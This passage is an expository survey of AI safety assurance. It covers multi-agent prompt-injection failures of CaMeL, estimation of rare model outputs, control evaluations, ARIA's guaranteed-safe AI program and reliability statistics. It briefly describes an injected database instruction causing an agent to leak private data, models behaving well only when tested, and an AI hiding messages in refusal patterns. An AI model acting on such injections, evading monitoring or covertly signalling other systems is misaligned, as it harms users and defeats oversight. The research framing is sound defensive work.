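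The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, another wrote a summary and passed it on, and the third sent messages. The third agent treated everything it received as its user's request, including a hostile instruction from the database, and sent private data to an outsider. The system violated the guarantee even though each agent followed its own plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every such system that uses an untrusted data source has this weakness.

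The problem is barely visible in the measured rates. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with a corrected version that passes instructions and untrusted data separately. A rate of 0.2% might look acceptable under a probabilistic test, but an attacker who knew about the gap could target it. The proof shows that the gap exists, however rarely it appears in tests. With the correction, agents also complete fewer tasks, though the drop is modest for the strongest models.

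### Estimating the probability of an output nobody has seen

When no design can rule out a failure, we may still be able to estimate its probability without observing it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for doing this on very small models with one to four layers. The methods estimated how often, on random inputs, a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular word. The true probabilities, which Wu and Hilton found by running each model about four billion times, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would rarely produce the word.

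One method is *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the failure more common, rather than from the original distribution p. It corrects for this by weighting each failure by p(x)/q(x). Suppose a pattern on the floor appears on one trip in a million and makes the robot fail half the time. If we show the robot this pattern in half of 1,000 tests, we should see about 250 failures. Each has a weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002, so the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in two million, which matches the true rate.

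This only works if we can find inputs that cause the failure, which an attacker must also do. Wu and Hilton instead use the model's activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a word. They split each set of activations into two parts and combine every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples become over four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the failure. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which may be false.

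Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two methods in their experiments, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But sometimes a search can't work even in principle. If a model's output is a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled number that can't be reversed, we can easily estimate the probability of any particular output but can't find an input that produces it.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested these methods further on the same small models. For the rarest words, the search-based methods often found no examples and estimated the probability as zero, which would be dangerous to mistake for proof that the output is impossible. The method based on recombining activations tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, just as a one-in-a-million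 chance can be split into six successive one-in-ten chances. Its estimates were less biased, but their errors varied more from word to word. The best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates, which are usually worse than overestimates when setting a safety limit.

### Forecasting from a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply a different method to full-sized models. They measure the probability that a model's response to each query shows some unwanted behavior. Most of these probabilities are tiny, so much of the risk often comes from the few worst queries. A larger deployment will include even worse queries.

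Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues find that −log Q(n) often follows a power law, which means that it shrinks by about the same factor each time n becomes ten times larger. They fit the law to the ten worst queries in a test and then extend it. For example, suppose that this factor is one half:

| Number of queries, n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Probability for the worst query |
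|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

The worst query in a test of 1,000 would almost never produce the behavior, but the worst of 100,000 is forecast to produce it one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst probability among as many as 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler statistical method. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. This accuracy may be enough to warn a developer of a problem, but not to show that a system meets a strict risk limit. They extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, and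 going from 1,000 queries to a billion would require six.

The method also assumes that the queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, so it predicts what happens when many more people use a model in the same way, but not when an attacker adapts to the model. Searching directly for failures also has limits. Jones and colleagues point out that it can find failures too rare to ever matter and miss others because it searches in the wrong place.

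The model itself may also behave differently in tests than in use. Wu and Hilton discuss the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use, and behaves well only in training. A low failure rate in tests would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in use. To detect such a model, they suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behavior over a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model might encounter in use. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a large model.

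### The logic of control evaluations

A *control evaluation* tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would prevent harm even if the system were trying to cause it. The result can support a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its simplest form, the argument is:

1. The system may have harmful intentions.
2. In tests that assumed such intentions, the safeguards failed at a rate of at most r.
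3. A system with harmful intentions would do no better in use than in the tests.
4. Therefore the rate of failure in use is at most r, whatever the system's intentions.

Premise 1 is possibilistic, because it treats bad intentions as possible without assigning them a probability. Premise 2 is probabilistic, because it relies on a measured rate, which has the usual sampling error. Developers therefore don't have to estimate the probability that a system is hostile, which may be the hardest number to justify. But the conclusion depends on premise 3, and the results for prompt injection show how far a rate can rise when the adversary is stronger than the one in the tests.

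## Guaranteed-safe AI and worst-case probabilities

The mix of possibilistic and probabilistic premises in a control evaluation can also serve as a general standard. Instead of one distribution over what may happen, the owner of a system keeps a set of distributions, containing all those that the evidence leaves credible. The *upper probability* of harm is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives to harm. If K is the set,

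upper probability of harm = the maximum of P(harm) over all P in K

A policy is acceptable if this number is at or below the limit λ.

If K contains a single distribution, this is the probabilistic test. Suppose instead that K contains every distribution over the outcomes that are possible under the model. If any of those outcomes is harmful, K includes a distribution that gives that outcome a probability of 1, so the upper probability of harm is 1. Otherwise it is 0. The policy therefore passes at any limit below 1 exactly when it passes the possibilistic test.

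Most useful sets lie between these extremes. Suppose the warehouse robot can injure someone only if it skids while a person is in the way. The owner's best guesses are a 2% chance that the robot skids and a 10% chance that someone is in the way when it skids. Floor tests show only that the first chance is at most 3%, and the shift plan shows only that the second is at most 20%.

| What the owner assumes | Upper probability of injury | At most 0.01? |
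|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2% and exactly 10% | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 | passes |
| At most 3% and at most 20% | 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 | passes |
| At most 3%, and nothing about people | 0.03 × 1 = 0.03 | fails |
| Nothing about either | 1 × 1 = 1 | fails |

In the third row, the owner knows nothing about where people are but still gets an upper limit of 3%, because the floor tests bound the skids. A purely possibilistic test would discard the floor test results.

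A set also avoids the problem in Grossi's example of four safeguards, where the estimated chance of disaster depended on how the possibilities were listed. If we know nothing about the safeguards, the probability of disaster can be anything from 0 to 1, however we list the possibilities. This range accurately reflects our ignorance but is unhelpful, because a system with an upper probability of 1 fails at every useful limit.

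Random choices can lower an upper probability. Suppose a worker is standing in one of two narrow aisles, the owner doesn't know which, and the robot must drive through one of them. If the robot always takes the north aisle, the upper probability of a collision is 1. If it tosses a fair coin to choose, and the worker's position doesn't depend on the result, every distribution in the set gives a collision probability of 0.5. Under the possibilistic test the coin makes no difference, because a collision is possible either way.

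### Where the idea comes from

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where we can't. Economists now call the second case *Knightian uncertainty*. The statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* developed a general theory of *imprecise probability*. Walley explains upper and lower probabilities through betting. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. Your lower probability of rain is the highest price at which you would buy the ticket, and your upper probability is the lowest price at which you would sell it. If you have a precise probability, the two prices are the same. Someone who knows little about the weather might buy at 20 cents, sell at 70 cents and refuse to trade in between.

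Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, developed *infra-Bayesianism* with Alexander Appel to apply a similar idea to learning agents. An ordinary Bayesian learner assumes that one of its hypotheses describes the world exactly, which is unrealistic if the world is more complicated than the learner. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility.

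Dalrymple (2024) argues in *Safeguarded AI* that probabilities alone aren't enough, because some collections of possibilities come with no probability distribution, or even a natural way to spread probability evenly over them. He therefore wants models that can combine probabilities with *nondeterminism*, the computer science term for listing what may happen without saying how likely it is. He notes that Kosoy and Appel, working on AI safety, arrived at almost the same mathematical structure as researchers who were combining probability and nondeterminism in computer programs.

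### World model, specification and verifier

Sets of distributions are part of the formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Their framework has three components:

- The *world model* gives, for each state and action, a set of distributions over the next state and over what the system will observe. The set may contain just one distribution.
- The *safety specification* assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of a policy and a world model.
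- The *verifier* calculates or bounds that number.

A system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within a permitted range. If that result is the upper probability of harm and the range is 0 to λ, this is the standard described above. Dalrymple and colleagues add that society should ideally decide what risk is acceptable through collective deliberation, and that the world model should cover all future effects that matter to the specification, preferably by overapproximating them.

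Because the sets are defined separately for each step, the worst case over a whole trip can be too pessimistic. Suppose there is one oil spill, in either the north or the south aisle, and the robot has a 3% chance of skidding in the aisle with the spill. A trip through both aisles carries a 3% risk. But a model that allows a skid probability of up to 3% in each aisle gives an upper probability of 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%, as if there were two spills. The model is still a sound overapproximation, so a safety check based on it can't pass an unsafe trip, but it might fail an acceptable one. An engineer can fix this by making the spill's location part of the state and checking both possible starting states.

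Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions are implicit in the training data and the software |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people wrote |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
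| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 is the possibilistic extreme. It suits a property that depends only on the system itself, such as whether a program always sorts a list correctly. No robot could satisfy a rule against injuring people at this level, because in some possible world a person gets hurt whatever the robot does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest mixing levels within one system, with strict models of its sensors and weaker models of social life.

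They rank verifiers separately:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 to 3 | Tests, from improvised ones to standard ones with randomized details |
| 4 and 5 | An automated search for failures, which at level 5 also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 and 7 | A method that would eventually cover every input if it ran forever |
| 8 | Such a method, with a known limit on what it has left uncovered so far |
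| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be a proof that it is 0 |
| 10 | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need both a verifier at level 8 or above and a good world model. A flawless level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator shows only that the system is safe in the simulator. A third scale ranks specifications, from having none, through handwritten rules for a few limited properties, to a complete formal account of everything people might want.

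### People as a set of possible behaviors

A robot's world model often has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable, since a model that good would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest defining a set of possible behaviors instead, and requiring the verifier to check that the specification holds for each one. The behaviors can be random. For instance, the set might contain every way of walking in which a worker looks up at a crossing at least 90% of the time.

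Bounding how far a person could move is easier than predicting what they will do. Suppose the specification forbids contact between a person and a moving robot. The robot detects a worker five meters away and brakes, stopping within 1.5 seconds and one meter. If workers can move in any direction at up to two meters a second, the worker covers at most three meters in that time, so at least one meter is left between them when the robot stops. The proof doesn't require knowing the worker's intentions or assigning probabilities to their movements.

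The result depends on which worker behaviors the set includes. If a worker might run at four meters a second, the worker and robot could close seven meters before the robot stops, so the robot would have to detect people from farther away or drive more slowly. If the set includes workers who leap out from behind a rack directly in front of the robot, no moving robot passes. Somebody has to decide which behaviors to leave out, and this decision has the same weakness as the list of design-basis accidents at a nuclear plant.

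### A limit for every starting condition

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, launched a program called Safeguarded AI to develop systems of this kind. Dalrymple, its first director, expressed its goal as a condition for deployment:

for every C in I, E[trajectory is unsafe | C] ≤ p%

Here I is an infinite family of plausible initial conditions, and C is one of them. "Trajectory is unsafe" counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, so its expected value is the probability of an unsafe trajectory. The formula is therefore possibilistic about the initial conditions and probabilistic about what happens next.

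If the initial condition C is chosen at random, the overall risk is a weighted average of the risks under each possible condition, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the risk under the worst condition is within the limit, the overall risk is too, so there is no need to estimate how likely each condition is.

Suppose the robot has an accident on 0.01% of trips over a dry floor and 2% of trips over a wet one, and the floor is wet on 1% of trips. The average risk is about 0.03%. If the limit is 0.1%, the robot passes a test of its average risk but fails ARIA's test, because its 2% risk on wet floors is above the limit. The owner could have the robot stop whenever it detects water. Removing wet floors from I would also make the robot pass, but this is legitimate only if something else keeps the robot off wet floors.

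Dalrymple contrasts this standard with two common ones. In an evaluation, a developer measures how often a model gives unsafe answers to a fixed set of questions. In red-teaming, skilled testers try to get an unsafe answer from the model, and the developer releases it if they fail. Both can reveal a problem but provide little assurance about inputs nobody tried.

Dalrymple wanted to meet the stricter standard mainly by using AI. AI systems would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would audit every change. Other AI systems would train the controller and search for a proof that the controller satisfied the formula, and a small, formally verified program would check the proof. He called this arrangement a *gatekeeper*.

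In a later version of the thesis, Dalrymple relaxed the standard of proof to also accept estimates that are certain to become correct only with unlimited computation, provided the method included adversarial training. Such an estimate may still be too low when the computation stops, so a system could appear to satisfy the formula when it does not.

### Harm that would not have happened otherwise

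The original thesis also gives an example of a specification:

Pr(someone is harmed if the AI acts, and the same person isn't harmed if it does nothing) < 10⁻⁴

To evaluate this, we choose one set of values for everything unknown, such as where people are standing and which parts are about to fail. We run the world model twice with those values, once with the AI controller and once with a controller that does nothing, and compare what happens to each person. We then repeat this with other sets of values, drawn at random according to their probabilities.

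Suppose only one worker is at risk and we make 100,000 draws:

| Harmed if the AI acts? | Harmed if it does nothing? | Draws | Counts against the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30 | No |
| Yes | No | 5 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 20 | No |
| No | No | 99,945 | No |

The counterfactual probability of harm is 5 in 100,000, or 0.00005, so the controller passes. It would pass even if the first row had 3,000 cases instead of 30, because in those cases the worker would have been hurt anyway.

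The 20 cases in which the AI protects the worker don't count in its favor. A controller that prevented 500 injuries and caused 20 would fail, with a 0.0002 probability of causing an injury, even though the worker would be far safer with it. This is stricter than the approach of Richens and colleagues, who let benefits offset some harm. The example also counts an accident that injures one person the same as one that injures a thousand.

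As written, the example uses a single distribution over the unknowns, so it is a probabilistic test with a counterfactual definition of harm. Adding "for every C in I" turns it into a limit on an upper probability. This matters here because the comparison depends on a causal model, and reasonable causal models may give different results.

### What ARIA dropped and what it kept

ARIA's program originally had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to train AI systems to use those tools, and applications. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explains why the agency stopped choosing a team for the machine learning part shortly before applications closed. The last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the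 abilities he had planned to fund, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant anyway.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, then became its director, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In her revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, she confirms that ARIA canceled the machine learning part and moved its £18 million to the tools. She also gives up the program's original political goal of building an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. She now considers such a consensus less likely to come in time.

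The original thesis shows why consensus mattered. Dalrymple modeled two competitors who each choose between safe designs and mainstream AI, with a 0.6% chance of disaster for safe designs and a 50% chance for mainstream ones. On a scale where disaster is worth 0 and winning the race with mainstream AI that causes no disaster is worth 1, the expected payoffs to one competitor are:

| Own choice | If the other chooses safe designs | If the other chooses mainstream AI |
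|---|---|---|
| Safe designs | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each competitor does best by matching the other. Both would prefer that everyone choose safe designs, but a competitor who doubts the other's intentions should choose mainstream AI. The figures are assumptions, and they also depend on safe designs taking only ten years and earning about 17% of what unrestricted AI would earn in the meantime. Under those assumptions, a proof of concept wouldn't be enough unless competitors expected others to adopt it.

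The revision changed the program's applications more than its mathematical standard. Ammann still wants models that handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, and specifications that can limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. The program, which is due to end in late 2027, will start with cybersecurity and move later to areas such as energy and medical devices. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple suggested that a first demonstration could be a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems that now communicate over the internet.

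Software is a sensible place to start because people design its transitions instead of having to discover them. Ammann also cites the precedent of HACMS, a US military research program whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But success with firewalls would be weak evidence that anyone can write an adequate model of a hospital or an economy.

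### Can anyone write a sound model of biology?

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI mostly accept that proofs are useful. Their main objection concerns the world model:

1. A proof of real-world safety needs a model that includes everything the system might cause.
2. For biology and human behavior, nobody knows enough to write such a model, unless it admits almost anything.
3. If the model leaves something out, the proof may approve a harmful action. If the model admits almost anything, the proof will approve nothing useful.
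4. Therefore formal proofs can't make AI safe in the areas where people worry about it most.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework moves the problem into the world model without solving it. He criticizes, for example, a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He thinks this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't even know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Andrew Dickson similarly argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of formal rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions.

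Ammann replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, before she became director. She argues that a guarantee doesn't require precise predictions. Predicting how often a person will cough after catching a virus would take an impossible amount of data, but we could show that the virus can't infect humans at all by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, it can't cause an infection. This method overestimates the danger, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

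The example counters the claim that only a complete simulation of the body would be enough, but it doesn't refute premise 2. The check would need a proven bound on its errors in predicting how proteins interact, and it would have to cover the variation in surface proteins between people. It also addresses only infection, and a sequence that codes for a toxin or a wheat disease could harm people without infecting anyone. Ammann acknowledges that the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities.

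A narrower specification avoids most of these difficulties. The easier early projects that Dalrymple and colleagues list include synthesizers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. An engineer can prove, without modeling the human body, that a machine never produces a sequence on a given list. Biologists would have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and the proof wouldn't protect against a dangerous sequence they missed.

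### Can anyone write a sound model of the mind?

Human psychology is a harder case because we can put an upper bound on how fast a worker runs, but we have no comparable bound on what a conversation might lead someone to do. If the set of possible behaviors includes every response to every message, then any message could lead to harm, so the system can never send one. If the set leaves out some responses, we need evidence that a very persuasive AI couldn't get a person to respond in those ways.

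In her reply, Ammann partly concedes the point. She doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She expects it to work in well-understood areas such as power grids and supply chains. For these areas, she proposes a way to use an AI that might be able to manipulate people. The method doesn't require modeling people's minds. Instead, the AI must prove that its answer is correct and that it is the *only* correct answer. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information.

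Many problems have more than one good solution. If there are 1,024 acceptable delivery schedules, the AI's choice among them could convey ten bits of information. The owner can make the answer unique by asking for the cheapest schedule, with ties broken alphabetically, but this makes the proof harder. Ammann suggests that we could instead let the choice convey a small, bounded amount of information.

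Small amounts of information add up, just as small risks do. A thousand answers could convey up to 1,000 bits, enough to encode a sentence of 125 characters. A message hidden in a pattern of refusals is unlikely to manipulate anyone who isn't looking for it, though it might carry instructions to another AI system. Response times could convey more information unless engineers fix them in advance. Still, the assumption that a person can safely receive a given number of bits is much simpler than a theory of persuasion and easier to argue about. But the restriction prevents the AI from explaining anything, advising anyone or writing freely, which are among its most valuable uses.

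Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general defense of world models. They argue that if an AI system is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, then the world must be predictable enough for someone to model it accurately. This doesn't quite follow, because the accurate model may exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can audit. A safety proof also has to cover every plan the system might choose, while an attacker needs to predict the results of just one successful plan.

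Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI make a stronger argument when they say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on threat modeling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. The two overlap, because writing a world model requires asking the same question. A formal model adds the most when threats interact in too many ways for people to work through by hand.

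Dickson also predicted that AI would help more with finding proofs than with modeling and specification, where he sees the greatest difficulties. Ammann partly agrees in her 2026 thesis. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so she wants tools that help people examine these by showing them counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

### When the model is wrong

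A world model doesn't have to be perfect for a proof to be worth something. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose someone has proved that a policy satisfies its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Then the policy satisfies the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

because the proof applies whenever the model is right at every step. For a robot that takes one step a second, with ε at one in a million, the bound is:

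| Period of operation | Steps | Probability of meeting the specification is at least |
|---|---|---|
| About 17 minutes | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| One eight-hour shift | 28,800 | 97.2% |
| A year of 250 shifts | 7.2 million | 0.07% |

The last figure means that the proof provides almost no assurance over a whole year unless we know more about the errors in the model. It doesn't mean that the robot will almost certainly hurt someone, because most errors in a model are probably harmless, such as a box that is slightly heavier than expected.

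The formula (1 − ε)^n is exact only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given no earlier error, like the conditional risk that Plaut and colleagues use. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guarantee is slightly weaker: 1 − nε. With two steps and ε = 0.1, the bounds are 0.81 and 0.80.

If the proof allows some risk, that risk adds to the risk from errors in the model. Suppose a verifier shows that the upper probability of harm in the model is 0.0001 over 1,000 steps. With ε at one in a million, errors in the model contribute up to 0.001, so the total could be as high as 0.0011. The bound on model error is then ten times the verified risk, so a tighter proof would hardly reduce the total.

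Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This helps if the new verification uses what people have learned in the meantime. If it uses the same model, a thousand approvals for 1,000 steps each still add up to a million steps, and the overall bound falls to 37%.

They also recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If observations contradict the model, a simpler backup controller takes over. Ammann describes a version in which the verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps. The proof is then easier to find because it covers a short period, much as a shield can check one action at a time. But a monitor can act only on errors that become visible before they do harm. If nothing shows that the floor is too weak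 until the robot falls through it, the backup takes over too late.

Keeping the bound at 99.9% for a year of shifts would require an ε of about one in seven billion. Someone would have to justify that number from samples or from knowledge of how the warehouse works, or else find a cautious bound that doesn't need it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives one such bound, based on weighing many competing models of the world.

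## What data can show about rare transitions

To justify an error rate of one in seven billion steps from samples alone, the owner would have to watch about 21 billion steps without finding an error in the model. At one step a second, that would take a single robot more than 650 years.

### How long a rare event can stay hidden

As in the earlier calculation for policy A, an event with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never occurring in n independent trials. If p is one in a million, the event has about a 37% chance of never occurring in a million trials.

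The same formula gives an upper bound on p after a clean record. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were higher than that, a clean record of n trials would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians therefore call 3/n a 95% upper bound. This doesn't mean p has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, because that chance also depends on what we believed before the trials.

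| Clean trips | 95% upper bound per trip | Time for one robot at two minutes a trip |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | one in a thousand | 100 hours |
| 3 million | one in a million | 11 years |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 11,400 years |

A fleet of 10,000 robots could complete the trips in the last row in just over a year, provided their software didn't change during that time. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion trips.

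Only relevant trials count toward n. If no robot has ever braked on a wet ramp, a million trips provide no direct evidence about braking there. The trials must also be independent. A thousand trips on one dry afternoon share the same weather, so as a test of how weather affects the robot, they are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into this limit when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour mission in a billion. At that rate, the average time to failure is ten billion hours, so testers with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because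 such systems are so expensive.

Testers could instead fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyze, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail.

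Faster testing helps only if the system rarely makes decisions. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing a system that makes one decision a month would take 16 days. A flight control system makes ten or more decisions a second, so testing it would still take at least 1.14 million years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a system with a clean record will probably keep working. For someone who starts with no opinion, the chance that a system lasts another s hours after t hours without a failure is t/(t + s). After 1,000 clean hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. It needs a billion clean hours to have an even chance of lasting a billion more. Someone who expects a million more hours after a clean 1,000-hour test must have already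 expected roughly a million before the test.

Such a strong initial belief needs its own evidence. One source is the track record of the method that produced the system. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to success on the next attempt. Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, far below the confidence that a limit of one in a billion requires.

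In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

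The safety argument may also contain a mistake. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) describes the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are very improbable as "so often wrong". Suppose an analysis puts the chance of failure at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed and the true figure is one in 100,000. The overall chance of failure is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

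One of Littlewood and Strigini's suggestions connects the possibilistic and probabilistic tests. They point out that proofs and careful debugging are evidence that a system has no faults, not that it has a particular failure rate. Such evidence supports a *probability of perfection*, which for a safety specification is a degree of belief that the system passes the possibilistic test. If we are justifiably 99.9% confident that an accident is impossible, the chance of ever having one is at most 0.1%, however long the system runs. That confidence is hard to justify, because a clean test record can't distinguish a perfect system from one that fails very rarely.

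### What unseen transitions do to each test

Suppose engineers count how often the brakes hold on the warehouse ramp, and they hold all 1,000 times. If the brakes actually fail an average of once in 10,000 times, the engineers had about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

The simplest way to build a model is *maximum likelihood estimation*, which sets each probability to its observed share. The data contain no brake failures, so brake failure gets a probability of zero. A graph search then finds no path from braking to a collision, so a policy that brakes on the ramp passes the possibilistic test. The classical shield therefore lets the robot drive onto the ramp. This result is wrong, and nothing in the model shows that it is uncertain.

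If the engineers instead keep every transition that the samples don't rule out, they have to keep all of them, because a finite sample never rules out a transition completely. Any action might then lead to any state, including a collision. Every place in the model gets a mark, so no shield exists, and even a robot that stays at its charging point fails.

An upper bound on the probability improves gradually as clean samples accumulate:

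| Times the brakes held | Failure possible if we omit unseen transitions? | Failure possible if we keep them all? | 95% upper bound | At most 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | Yes | 0.03 | fails |
| 1,000 | No | Yes | 0.003 | fails |
| 10,000 | No | Yes | 0.0003 | passes |

The bound is no help if the limit is far below 1/n. With 10,000 samples and a limit of one in a million, the ramp fails the test even if its brakes are perfect.

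The expected-harm test has the same problem and also needs a cap on how bad an accident can be. If an accident causes at most 1,000 units of harm and the limit is 0.0005 units per trip, the owner needs about six million clean trips. If a trip might start the fire that destroys the city, which counts as ten billion units of harm, the owner needs about 60 trillion clean trips.

Because risks accumulate, even a good bound on the risk of a single use becomes useless if the system runs with no fixed end. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if each toss has any chance of landing heads and 0 otherwise, and no finite run of tails can show which is true.

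Kueffner and colleagues also identify a common error. In many methods, researchers collect some data, calculate an interval and, if it is too wide, collect more and recalculate, claiming the full confidence level each time. This is like repeating an experiment until the result looks right. Suppose the owner needs 3,000 clean trips in a row and restarts the count after each accident. A robot with an accident rate of 0.002, twice the limit, will eventually succeed. On average this takes about 200,000 trips and 400 accidents, but the owner's final figure includes only the last 3,000 trips.

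A *confidence sequence* fixes this with bounds that hold at every moment simultaneously, so testers can stop whenever they like. It can also need less data. Kueffner and colleagues' software needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best, but it still assumes that engineers know which transitions exist.

### Assuming a smallest probability

Engineers who don't know which transitions exist can assume that every real one has at least some minimum probability. If this minimum is 0.001 and an action is sampled n times in a given state, the chance of never seeing a particular transition is at most 0.999ⁿ, which falls to one in a million after about 13,800 samples. The action can have at most 1,000 possible results, because each has a probability of at least 0.001. The chance of missing any of them after that many samples is therefore at most one in a thousand.

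Larger models don't need many more samples per action. A model with a million combinations of state and action could have a billion transitions. Sampling each combination about 34,500 times would reduce the chance of missing even one transition to one in a million. The engineers could then delete every transition they hadn't seen, and the possibilistic test would again give useful results.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether the observed transitions are the only possible ones. Engineers calculate a lower bound on the probability of each observed transition and add up the bounds. If the remaining probability is smaller than the minimum a possible transition can have, there can be no others. Suppose the minimum is 1% and an action has given the same result in all 300 samples. The lower bound on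 that result's probability is about 98.8%, so another result with a probability of 1.2% could still exist. After 1,000 identical results, the lower bound is 99.6%, which rules out other results because the remaining 0.4% is below the minimum.

The assumption is risky because it can exclude the danger the engineers are looking for. A minimum of 0.001 implies that no single transition has a one-in-a-million probability. If the brakes fail once in a million times, 13,800 samples have about a 99% chance of missing the failure. The engineers will then delete that transition and report a one-in-a-million chance that they missed it. They could lower the minimum to one in a billion, but then they would need 13.8 billion samples of every action in every state.

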